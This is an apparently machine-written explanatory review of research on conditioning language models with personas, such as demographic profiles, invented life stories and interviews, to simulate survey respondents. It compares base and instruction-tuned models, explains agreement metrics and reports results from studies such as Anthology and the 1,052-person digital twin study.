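# Whether conditioning a language model on a life story makes its stated values those of a real person

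## What it means for a model to state a person's values

Survey researchers find out what people value by asking them. Since about 2022, some have put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after giving the model a description of a person to answer as. The description may be a few facts such as age and party, a life story that a model made up, or an interview with a real person. Researchers call the simulated respondent a persona. They call a set of personas a silicon sample when it replaces a human sample. The method is cheap and fast, and companies now sell it. Researchers disagree about whose values, if anybody's, the answers express.

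### One question, three prompts

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, regularly surveys a standing group of adults called the American Trends Panel. One question is whether it is good or bad for society that fewer Americans belong to an organized religion, with five possible answers from "very good" to "very bad." A researcher can ask a model this question in at least three ways.

With no persona, the prompt contains only the question. A demographic profile puts a few facts before the question, such as that the respondent is a 68-year-old white man, Protestant and Republican, who left school at 18. A backstory puts an invented first-person life narrative there instead. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) prints one that a language model wrote. Its narrator is in their 60s, grew up poor in the backwoods,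 and remembers a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on red roses when the narrator would rather have had bread and milk. The printed passage does not mention religion or politics.

In a hypothetical case, the model answers "neither good nor bad" to the bare question, "very bad" when given the profile and "somewhat bad" when given the life story. The answers differ because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word based on all the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. After "Can you come," the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. A persona likewise changes the text before the answer, which shifts the probabilities of the five possible answers.

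The reply to the bare question depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so its reply draws on a mixture of the voices in its training data. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to act as a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this training brings out one character, the Assistant, from the many the model learned to imitate. If they are right, "neither good nor bad" is the Assistant's reply and is little evidence of the public's views.

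A profile shifts the answer toward whatever the training text associates with such people. Moon and colleagues favor a backstory because it gives the model more information, including traits that nobody listed. But a model wrote the backstory, so it also reflects that model's tendencies. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from census facts and let models add increasing amounts of invented detail. In one run, the simulated 2024 electorate moved left with each addition, until every US state voted Democratic. So the difference between "very bad" and "somewhat bad" might come from a more detailed portrayal of the person or from a slant in the writing, and we can't tell which from one answer.

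How well a model reproduces people's answers depends partly on whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from Pew. When the models answered as individual interviewees, the base models came closer to the human spread of answers in every setting. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their human size, while the tuned versions roughly doubled them. The tuned versions generally did better when asked directly what share of people would choose each answer.

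Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found an effect in the same direction in transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants, though the effects are small and the tasks mostly concern behavior, not opinions. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model in a persona is the Assistant playing a part, which narrows the range of answers. Another possible explanation is that tuning just makes output less random. Binz and colleagues checked this for their own data and concluded that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the tuned models did not keep the accuracy that it predicts. Outside researchers cannot repeat the comparison on the strongest models because the companies have not released the base versions.

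### Three claims

Someone who says that a persona's answers are "a real person's values" may be making any of three claims.

The weakest sense is a population match, in which the answers across many personas split the way the public's do. Published poll results can test this, because the test needs only the marginal distribution, which is the share of respondents choosing each answer to a single question.

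A stronger claim is that each persona is a possible person, whose answers to many questions form a profile that somebody could have. Testing this requires respondent-level data, in which each row holds one human's answers to the whole questionnaire, rather than poll percentages. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) points out that a silicon sample could reproduce every average in a survey and still combine opinions in ways not found in any human population. Even a possible person need not be a real one. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) makes a partly similar distinction between resembling a particular person and merely seeming human, and notes that a fictional character can do the latter.

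The strongest claim is that the model's stated values match those of one identified person. To test this, a researcher builds a persona from some of a real participant's interview or survey answers, then compares the model's responses with the answers held back. A persona built and scored this way is called a digital twin. An invented backstory can't be tested this way unless someone pairs it with a real respondent.

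If a model can match a population's answers without simulating anyone, then a match is not evidence that it has simulated someone. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026), who works at the company Minds AI Labs, gave models four demographic facts per persona and had panels of up to 500 personas tick answers to check-all-that-apply questions. Across nine pairings of model and questionnaire, the panels missed the published shares by an average of 12.39 percentage points. Direct estimates from the same model, with no personas, missed by an average of 6.27 points and were closer in all nine pairings. Doudkin does not conclude that direct questioning is always best, because personas that gave a probability for each option did slightly better still, missing by 5.34 points.

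A model can be fairly good at predicting the typical view of a kind of person but poor at predicting the view of any one of them. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey, and ran them on two models. The personas' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual respondent's answers.

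### How the practice developed

The founding results are now history, since they come from models many generations old. Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon sampling in 2022 with GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. Their problem was that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. They split the chance of a vote V into two parts, summed over kinds of people B:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

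The model is used to estimate P(V | B), how people of kind B vote. For P(B), how common such people are, the researchers used profiles from a national election survey instead of the model's own skewed mix. In 2016, the GPT-3 personas gave Donald Trump an average probability of 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the human respondents. Persona and respondent chose the same candidate 87 percent of the time. Among independents, they agreed only 62 percent of the time in 2016 and 53 percent in 2020. The profiles included party and ideology, which probably explains much of the agreement among everyone else.

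Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's background from them. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt, and should relate to one another, to demographics and to behavior as human answers do. They stated that none of this implies simulating a specific individual. Their term "backstories" can confuse later readers because it referred to demographic profiles written as sentences, not to life stories.

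*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned 1,498 Pew questions into a benchmark called OpinionQA and tested nine models on it. With no persona, the models differed from the US public on most topics about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers modestly closer to that group's. Moon and colleagues then used generated life stories as personas instead of lists of facts. Other teams modeled real people, and one built digital twins of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. A stored collection like this that researchers can ask new questions is called an agent bank.

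By mid-2026, Lam and colleagues had found 75 preprints that used some form of silicon sampling. They also gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents. The model recovered average opinions moderately well, but it understated how much people differ and distorted how opinions relate to one another, both problems reported with earlier models.

### What people use it for

Market researchers use personas to gauge opinion and to test questionnaires before paying for fieldwork. One vendor, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions more personal possible uses, such as twins that would negotiate or date on their owner's behalf.

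Pollsters are more guarded. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) describes how Pew built digital twins of its own panelists in 2026 and checked them by race, age and party. Yet Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president for methods, said in May that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to the news report *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). These accounts are consistent if Pew built the twins to test the method and not to produce findings for publication.

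Researchers also use personas in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. The personas stand in for users of different backgrounds, so that researchers can see whether a model adapts to those users or treats some groups unfairly. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, reviewed 63 such papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 43 percent targeted an undifferentiated "general population," and only 35 percent discussed whether their personas were representative.

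Batzner and colleagues propose a persona transparency checklist with six headings. Application covers the task and its setting, population covers whom the personas represent and by which attributes, and data source covers where the personas came from. Ecological validity covers whether they resemble real users in realistic situations. Reproducibility covers sharing the code and the full set of personas, and generalizability covers baselines, comparisons across groups, funding and limitations. The checklist makes it much easier to see which claim a paper is making, but it sets no pass mark, and a paper could complete every item without showing that its personas match any real person. The scorecard in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) goes further by tying each proposed use of a silicon sample to the evidence it requires.

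### Measuring agreement

An invented example shows what the common measures detect. Five people answer the religion question on a scale from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad), and answer it again two weeks later. Three methods each produce a persona for every person.

| Person | Answer | Two weeks later | Shuffled personas | Muted personas | Identical personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
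| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Carl | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Dina | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

| Measure | Shuffled | Muted | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation with the person | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Individual accuracy is the share of answers on which persona and person agree exactly. It needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the modal baseline, which is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. Here that answer is 3 and the baseline is 60 percent, so the muted personas do no better on this measure than a method that ignores who is answering.

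Correlation instead measures whether people with higher scores have personas with higher scores. The muted personas are in exactly the right order and have a correlation of 1, even though their scores miss those of both people with strong views. Correlation is undefined for the identical personas because their scores don't vary.

The two distances compare whole distributions without matching answers to individuals. Total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps between the human and simulated shares, which equals the fraction of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match. The shuffled personas score zero, a perfect population match, even though they get four of five people wrong. Wasserstein distance also counts how far along the scale the answers must move, so it separates the muted personas from the identical ones. Santurkar and colleagues divide it by the largest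 possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The identical personas still score 0.8 on that scale.

"Accuracy" in this literature can also mean a score that gives partial credit for near misses, which can mislead. Kinzinger and Hartmann give a twin 0.833 for answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the human said 5. By that rule, the identical personas score 0.80. In a large study of twins that Kinzinger and Hartmann summarize, random answers scored 0.629.

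People do not always give the same answer when asked again. Retest agreement is how often they do, here four times out of five, because Ben changed an answer from 3 to 4. Some researchers divide a twin's accuracy by this figure, which raises the muted personas' score from 60 percent to 75. The 85 percent that *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites from an early interview study is such a ratio, not the share of questions answered correctly. The correction is reasonable because a single answer is a noisy measure of what someone thinks, but it raises the score unless people repeat themselves perfectly.

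All of these measures use survey answers as the target, and what people say in a survey can differ from what they do. Even the votes in the study by Argyle and colleagues were self-reported. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that the 1,052 interview-based twins reached 0.83 of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, a long-running US attitude survey, but 0.66 on economic games. The gap does not measure how far people depart from their stated values, and games may be harder to predict for other reasons. Still, a good score on predicting what people say does not establish that a model can predict what they will do.

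## The case for invented life stories

The researchers who favor invented backstories, most of them in one group at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that the values come from the people who wrote the model's training text. They say a backstory doesn't need to describe a real person, only to pick out the right kind of writer.

### Many authors in one model

Hundreds of millions of people wrote the text that a base model learned to continue, and Moon and colleagues call the result a mixture of voices. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, states the idea as a formula, which in simplified form is

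P(reply | text) = Σ P(reply | text, author) × P(author | text)

The sum is over kinds of author, where "author" covers a writer's identity, beliefs, desires and intentions. Training raises the probability the model gives to what people actually wrote next. With representative text and ideal training, its probabilities would approach how often people write each continuation.

A life story can change a model's answer to a survey question without mentioning the question, because it changes which authors are likely. Suppose there are only two kinds of author, devout and secular, and 60 percent of devout authors and 10 percent of secular ones would call the decline of organized religion "very bad" for society. If the prompt leaves a 30 percent chance that the author is devout, the model should answer "very bad" 25 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1). A life story full of church suppers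 might raise the chance of a devout author to 80 percent, which would raise the share of "very bad" answers to 50 percent.

A long narrative can help because a list of age, income and education fits an enormous range of writers. In one story that Moon and colleagues print, the 23-year-old narrator came to New York from the Dominican Republic as a small child, plays guitar, and sits at the back of cinemas to get away from people who talk. Demographic forms don't cover that last habit, but it is some evidence of temperament, and so perhaps of how the narrator would answer other questions. Moon and colleagues expect long stories to narrow down even the writer's personality and mental health.

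*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) adds the psychologist Dan McAdams's theory that people build their sense of self from an evolving story about their lives. If McAdams is right, a life story is closer to what makes someone a particular person than any list of traits is.

Kang claims only that a model behaves as if it kept track of who is writing, not that it works through the formula. The argument is also limited by the training text's skew toward people who write online. In the invented case, the church-supper story still leaves a one-in-five chance that the author is secular, so running the same persona again can produce a different author. A longer story narrows the range of possible authors, but the argument doesn't imply that the range shrinks to one person.

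### Why the method needs a base model

On this view, instruction tuning removes the variety that the method depends on. When Moon and colleagues asked tuned models for a life story, the stories were short, evasive and vague. Even with a story in the prompt, the tuned models behaved only in positive and helpful ways. On a Pew survey about food, the tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-70B came within a Wasserstein distance of 0.413 of the human answers at best, while the base version came within 0.227.

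Kang looked for the same effect in conversation by having models from seven families write a person's next turn in dialogues from five collections. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words the person wrote. On Reddit threads, perplexity was about 13 for the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and about 86 for the tuned version. For Mistral Small, it rose only from about 11 to about 13, so the damage from tuning varies a lot between models.

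In the dialogues, tuning made models less like real users. In a travel-planning task, the assistant opened by asking how the user was doing, and the real person replied that they were fine. A tuned model playing the user instead asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, both taken from its list of assigned preferences. Tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people. However, the tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B reproduced the human mix of conversational moves, such as informing and requesting, about as well as its base version or better.

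Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, argue that tuning also makes the simulated population too nice. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Li and colleagues had found that model-written personas rarely mentioned hardship and moved a simulated electorate to the left. Moon, Kang and colleagues cite the effect in response, arguing that these are faults of tuned models, not of language models in general.

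The life stories in the 2024 paper fit that account. A base model produced narrators who had grown up on welfare, suffered abuse or never held a job. A tuned model, prompted to write as a man over 65 living on less than $20,000 a year, produced a retired academic who photographs landscapes and is grateful for his blessings. But the direct test would be to rerun the election with stories from a base model. Moon, Kang and colleagues studied economic games instead.

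### From an open question to a survey answer

For their 2024 method, Anthology, Moon and colleagues considered using real autobiographies and oral histories, but they found too few in public collections, and new interviews are expensive and raise privacy problems. So they had a language model write the life stories. The prompt was "Tell me about yourself," followed by short questions about age, upbringing, formative events and what matters to the speaker. They kept the wording plain because academic language led the model to produce more highly educated narrators.

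Davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, generated about 10,000 backstories at a sampling temperature of 1. At this setting, the program picks each word with the probability the model gives it. A lower temperature would favor the likeliest words more strongly and so produce more typical lives.

Many stories never mention the narrator's race or income, so the researchers estimated the personas' demographics. GPT-4o first searched each story for a stated age, income or education level. For everything else, the researchers put a demographic question after the story and had Llama 3 answer it 40 times. If 24 replies were "female," the persona counted as female with probability 0.6. Unlike a real respondent, a persona therefore has a spread of possible demographics.

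The next step was to pair stories with real Pew respondents. For each possible pair, a weight multiplies together the probabilities that the persona has each of the respondent's traits:

weight = P(trait 1 matches) × P(trait 2 matches) × … × P(trait k matches)

Suppose the respondent is a woman over 65 whose education ended with high school. After one story, 36 of 40 replies put the narrator over 65, 20 give high school as the highest level of education, and 24 say "female." The story's weight is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27. The real procedure used five traits, plus party on the political survey. Because the probabilities are multiplied, one bad mismatch gives a story a low weight even when the other traits match well. For example, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 is only 0.081. The weight measures only demographic fit, so a high weight does not mean that the narrator and the respondent think alike.

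Moon and colleagues then chose stories in two ways, which a second invented example can separate.

| Matching weight | Story X | Story Y |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Respondent B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Greedy matching gives each respondent the story with the highest weight, so A and B both get story X. One-to-one matching uses each story only once and picks the assignment with the highest total weight. Here it gives A the second-best story, Y, and gives X to B, for a total of 0.44 instead of 0.32 the other way round. Greedy matching gets closer fits from a limited pool, but Kang notes that reusing stories makes survey estimates more variable.

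After the matched story, the prompt lists the respondent's own demographic traits. Each Anthology persona therefore has both a life story and a demographic profile, so the experiments test whether a story adds anything to a profile, not whether it can replace one. Greedy matching can pair the same story with several different profiles in the sample.

Finally, the model answers the survey questions one at a time, with all earlier questions and answers left in the prompt and an instruction to keep them in mind. This imitates a real interview, but the model can also copy its earlier answers. Moon and colleagues saw this in the small Llama-3-8B, whose answers were closely correlated with one another but distributed very differently from human answers.

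### Results on three Pew surveys

The test used three waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. Wave 34, from 2018, had eight questions on food and health. The other two were from 2021. Wave 92 had seven questions on social change, including the one about organized religion, and wave 99 had six on artificial intelligence. The researchers compared the backstories with profiles that gave the same demographic facts in two formats, a set of questions and answers and a short first-person biography. They also tried "primed" backstories, which a tuned model wrote to fit a particular respondent's demographics.

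| Average Wasserstein distance (lower is better) | Wave 34 | Wave 92 | Wave 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B: question-and-answer profile | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3-70B: biography profile | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B: primed stories | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| Llama-3-70B: open-prompt stories, one-to-one | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3-70B: open-prompt stories, greedy | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
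| Mixtral-8x22B: question-and-answer profile | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral-8x22B: biography profile | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B: primed stories | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
| Mixtral-8x22B: open-prompt stories, one-to-one | 0.257 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
| Mixtral-8x22B: open-prompt stories, greedy | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama-3-70B, greedily matched stories did best on all three waves, but not by much. On wave 34 they scored 0.227, where lower is better, against 0.238 for the question-and-answer profile. Two halves of the human sample scored 0.057 against each other, so the stories closed 0.011 of the 0.181 gap between the profile and that human baseline. Moon and colleagues give no margin of error for the 0.011 improvement.

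The results with Mixtral were less favorable. The plain biography beat the open-prompt stories on waves 92 and 99, scoring 0.237 against 0.320 on wave 99. On wave 92, it beat even the best Anthology variant. Moon and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that Anthology outperformed the other methods on all metrics with both models.

The format of a profile could matter more than whether it contains a story. With Mixtral on wave 99, the same facts scored 0.237 as a biography and 0.395 as questions and answers (lower is better). Comparing stories only with the question-and-answer format would therefore have made them look like a great success. Primed stories, the kind that a tuned model writes, had the best score on that wave, 0.215, so tuned models may be able to write useful life stories, at least when a base model answers the questions.

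Moon and colleagues also measured whether the personas' answers to different questions correlate as people's do. They compared the personas' table of correlations between questions with the human table, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared differences) as the error. Greedily matched stories had a lower error than both profiles in five of six cases, though it was still far above the error between two halves of the human sample. On wave 34 with Llama-3-70B, the error was 1.070 for stories, 1.107 for the better profile and 0.418 between the human halves.

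The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 18 percent in matching human response distributions and 27 percent in consistency. According to the results section, both figures compare well-matched stories with randomly assigned ones, rather than with demographic profiles. On wave 34 with Llama-3-70B, matching lowered the distance from the human response distributions from 0.270 to 0.227 and the correlation error from 1.362 to 1.070. These are reductions of 16 and 21 percent from the starting values; the published figures appear to divide by the smaller, final values instead. Compared with the question-and-answer profile, the stories reduced the distance by about 5 percent.

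Randomly assigned stories scored 0.270, worse than either profile with no story, which suggests that a story that conflicts with the facts listed after it makes the results worse. The matching step is therefore essential, at least for Llama. With Mixtral, random assignment gave the lowest correlation error.

The advantage of stories over profiles held up better within groups. On wave 34 with Llama-3-70B, stories came closer to the human distribution for every age, race, education and sex category checked. But they fitted older respondents less well, with a distance of 0.200 for those under 50 and 0.303 for those 65 and over. One cause may be that only 7.7 percent of Anthology's narrators were 65 or older, against 22.7 percent of US adults, according to Kang's comparison with the census. The profiles also fitted older people worse, so the model itself probably contributes.

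All these scores test for a match at the population level, not whether a story can represent the individual respondent it is paired with. Later work also found low retest agreement for Anthology personas.

### Longer stories and partisan misperceptions

A model could do well on opinion surveys just by reproducing what outsiders think Democrats or Republicans believe. Kang and colleagues call this shallow binding. In deep binding, the persona answers as a real member of the group would. To distinguish the two, Kang and colleagues used questions on which partisans and their opponents are known to differ.

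They also changed how they generated the stories. A base model generated answers to a series of interview questions from the American Voices Project, a US oral history study, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. A tuned model checked each answer and rejected any that contained contradictions, computer code or stray text, such as a music credit. It could trigger a new answer but not rewrite one. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 470 for Anthology's, and the pool grew to about 40,000 stories.

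The first human benchmark was a 2022 Pew survey in which partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Democrats rated their own party 1.63 points more favorably than Republicans rated it. With Mistral Small, personas built from question-and-answer profiles showed almost none of this gap (0.05). Anthology's short stories raised it to 1.00 and the longer interviews to 1.02, so having a story mattered far more than its length. With Mixtral, the gap was 0.69 for the profiles, 0.71 for the short stories, and 1.26 for the interviews, so the short stories barely helped. Across five base models, the interview personas reproduced between 43 and 77 percent of the human gap.

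Kang and colleagues also gave backstories to GPT-4o, a tuned model, and had it first comment on the person in the role of various experts. The resulting gap, 1.26, was about as close to the human gap as the best base model's. But GPT-4o's answers varied so little that the standardized effect (the gap divided by the spread of answers) was 3.6, compared with 2.2 for humans. The Berkeley group would predict this variance compression from a tuned model.

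Longer stories did not always match the human results better. Another human study asked partisans how willing each side would be to subvert democracy for its own benefit. On the Republican side of the gap in their answers, Anthology's short stories came closer to the human figure than the interviews did in three of the five models, though the difference was negligible in one of the three. With Qwen2-72B, the biography profile produced gaps of 0.36 and 0.37, compared with human gaps of 0.45 and 0.40. The interviews raised the first to 0.38 and left the second at 0.37.

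The best evidence for deep binding comes from a study of what partisans think the other side thinks of them. People exaggerate how extreme those opinions are. With Llama-3.1-70B, all three profile formats got the direction of this error wrong for both parties, while both kinds of story got it right. The difference is specific to that model, since the profiles got the direction right in the other four.

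This paper's abstract also leads with a best case, an 87 percent improvement in distance from human answers. The largest reduction in its three main results tables is 81 percent, for one model and one party, compared with question-and-answer profiles. In the same setting, the interviews reduced the distance by 47 percent compared with Anthology's stories.

Kang and colleagues then varied the pool and the stories, using Mistral Small and the study of what partisans think the other side thinks. Raising the number of stories from 2,500 to 41,000 helped, and so did asking ten interview questions instead of one, which lengthened the average story from 598 words to 2,107. Screening out inconsistent stories reduced the distance by 41 percent for Democrats and 54 percent for Republicans. These results fit the idea that a coherent narrative narrows the range of authors.

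But part of the longer interviews' advantage on partisan topics may come from politics that the narrator states outright, and not from traits that nobody listed. The sample interview that Kang and colleagues print includes a direct question about the narrator's political views, and longer interviews may be more likely to contain one. Comparing interviews with and without the political answers would help settle this.

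### Sharing money with the other party

After simulating survey answers, the Berkeley group simulated how people act in economic games. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to give back. Four experiments with human participants between 2014 and 2019 had found that American partisans treat members of their own party more generously.

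In the games study, Moon and colleagues used interview-style stories and added temporal grounding and consistency filtering to the prompts. Temporal grounding is a short exchange before the game that establishes what year it is. Consistency filtering repeats the persona's identity and party during the game and screens out implausible replies. Profile-based personas also got both additions, so the comparison with stories was fair.

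The stories did clearly better here than on the Pew questions. In the 2019 dictator game, Democrats gave fellow Democrats 2.46 more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favored their own party by 2.33. Mixtral produced gaps of 2.62 and 2.37 with stories, and 2.15 and 1.87 with question-and-answer profiles. Across three models, four experiments and two parties, the stories came closest to the human gap in 21 of 24 comparisons.

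With a life story but neither addition, Mistral Small's personas showed gaps of 1.29 and 0.99 in that game, about half the human size. In the 2015 trust game they showed almost no favoritism (0.04 and 0.05), while people showed 0.65 and 1.22. Both additions together raised the personas' gaps there to 0.50 and 1.37. Moon and colleagues write that either addition helps by itself, but in the 2014 dictator game, adding only the date moved the average gap from 0.33 to 0.14, further from the human one. They tried the additions only on these four experiments, so a new experiment would be a stronger test.

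The team also used the personas to investigate why the 2019 dictator game found a much larger gap than the 2014 one. The original researchers had suggested that Americans had become more partisan. But the two experiments also recruited players differently and used different instructions, and the 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the partner's party. The team therefore simulated all eight combinations of year, wording and player pool with Mistral Small. Changing the wording added 1.18 to the gap, changing the year added 0.40, and changing the player pool made almost no difference (−0.02).

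This hypothesis about the human experiments is useful, and no single human study could have produced it so cheaply, but the simulation is weak evidence that it is true. The simulation shows that one model responds strongly to wording, and the Pew results had already shown that base models respond to the format of a profile alone. An experiment that gives both sets of instructions to people in the same year could test the hypothesis. Moon and colleagues expect the method to work only for periods that the training text covers well, such as 2015 to 2021, and not for 1950.

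### A public pool of stories

The most recent results come from *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source website where researchers can write a survey, choose a target population and put the questions to personas without programming. The site holds 34,907 interview-style backstories. Users can take the stories that best fit a description or, for samples of up to 50, fill equal quotas for groups such as men and women in each age range.

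As a check, Yu and colleagues repeated the three Pew tests with Llama-3.1-8B and got the best results so far for invented life stories. Greedily matched stories scored 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139 on waves 34, 92 and 99, while the better profile on each wave scored 0.235, 0.346 and 0.180. The stories' scores were 41 to 50 percent closer to the human floor than the profiles' scores, compared with 6 percent closer on wave 34 in 2024.

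Some of the progress since 2024 has nothing to do with stories. With a question-and-answer profile, the score on wave 34 improved from 0.432 for the older Llama-3-8B to 0.235 for Llama-3.1-8B. With stories, it improved more, from 0.416 to 0.147, as one would expect if longer stories help, but the model, the stories and the size of the pool all changed at once. On wave 92, however, the error in the correlations between answers was 1.414, worse than the 0.973 for Llama-3-70B in 2024.

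In a second test, of taste rather than opinions, Yu and colleagues showed the model 49 cartoons from the *New Yorker* caption contest, each with two captions. For each cartoon, the model chose the funnier caption 20 times with backstories and 20 times with short demographic descriptions. Its majority choice agreed with the human winner in 59.2 percent of contests with stories and 51.0 percent without, a difference well within the margin of error. The share of individual votes for the winning caption, a more sensitive measure, was 7.8 percentage points higher with stories (95 percent interval 3.2 to 12.8). The model was Google's instruction-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stories may have some effect even on the kind of model that the method's inventors reject.

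Yu and colleagues recommend the platform for drafting and testing questionnaires but say it cannot replace studies of people. The stories are all in English and do not change with events unless someone rewrites them. Their demographics are a model's guesses. Each story has a probability for every category, so one story can count partly as a woman of 30 and partly as a man of 50, and can represent what Yu and colleagues call "a small, demographically mixed group of people."

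## The case for real people's own accounts

Some researchers want personas that can be right or wrong about a particular person, which a persona representing a small, mixed group can't be. They argue that a model can answer as a particular person only when it has that person's own words or answers.

Suppose two men are both 50, white, conservative and Republican, but only one thinks that people should need a police permit to buy a gun. A model given only their demographics can't tell them apart. Inventing a life story for each man would distinguish them, but there is no reason to expect the invented difference to match the real one. The model needs evidence about each real man, which usually comes from interviews and surveys, though a record of his behavior could also work.

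Park, Zou and colleagues ran the main test of whether such evidence is enough in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, which first appeared in November 2024. By November 2026 they had revised the paper, using a newer model and fewer questions and making several corrections. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

### A two-hour interview and a retest

In mid-2024 the team recruited US adults through a survey firm, using quotas for age, sex, race, region, education and party. Each participant first spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interview used a shortened version of the script from the American Voices Project, the oral history study that Kang and colleagues also drew on. The script opens with a request for the person's life story, covers family, work, health, money, policing and politics, and ends with a question about what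 the person values most.

A language model, GPT-4o, determined when participants got a follow-up question. Someone who mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire might be asked about favorite trails, but someone who said "I am a dentist" got no follow-up. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. One described a rural town with more cows than people, an untreated head injury and a deeply depressed adolescence, and said that a Pink Floyd album had helped.

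Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey and took a 44-question test of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and openness. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The firm invited 1,458 people back, and the 1,052 who finished became the sample.

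Claude Opus 5.5, an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic, predicted each person's answers from one of five inputs. The first was a demographic profile with age, gender, race, ideology and party. The second was a self-written description, a short paragraph in which participants introduced themselves as they might to a stranger. Park and colleagues use the word "persona" only for this input. The other three were the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, and both together. When the input included survey answers, the researchers removed the questions the model had to predict.

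Some survey questions repeat interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother worked for pay for at least a year, so a model could get them right by copying from the interview. The researchers therefore checked all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question, using a classifier and then human review, and dropped 27 survey questions. The interview personas were right 72.4 percent of the time on all 177 questions and 69.4 percent of the time on the remaining 150.

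### How often the personas were right

| Source of the predicted answer | Individual accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the way from modal baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone (modal baseline) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 49% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
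| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later (retest agreement) | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first column holds the study's results, and the other two are calculated from it. With a demographic profile, Claude did only 1.1 percentage points better than a method that ignores who is answering. The interview added nine points to that, and the interview and survey answers together added more than 12.

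Claude accounts for little of the profile's poor result. Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model, gradient-boosted decision trees, on other participants' answers to each question. It reached 62.1 percent using the same five demographic facts. They then fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, by training it further on the profiles and participants' answers, and it reached 62.2 percent. Three quite different methods scored within two points of one another, so the five facts probably can't support much better predictions.

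Self-written descriptions did slightly worse than five demographic facts, so using a person's own words is not enough by itself. One sample paragraph, sincere and in the first person, mentions a working-class family, a love of nature and an interest in new restaurants, but it offers little help with a question about confidence in the courts.

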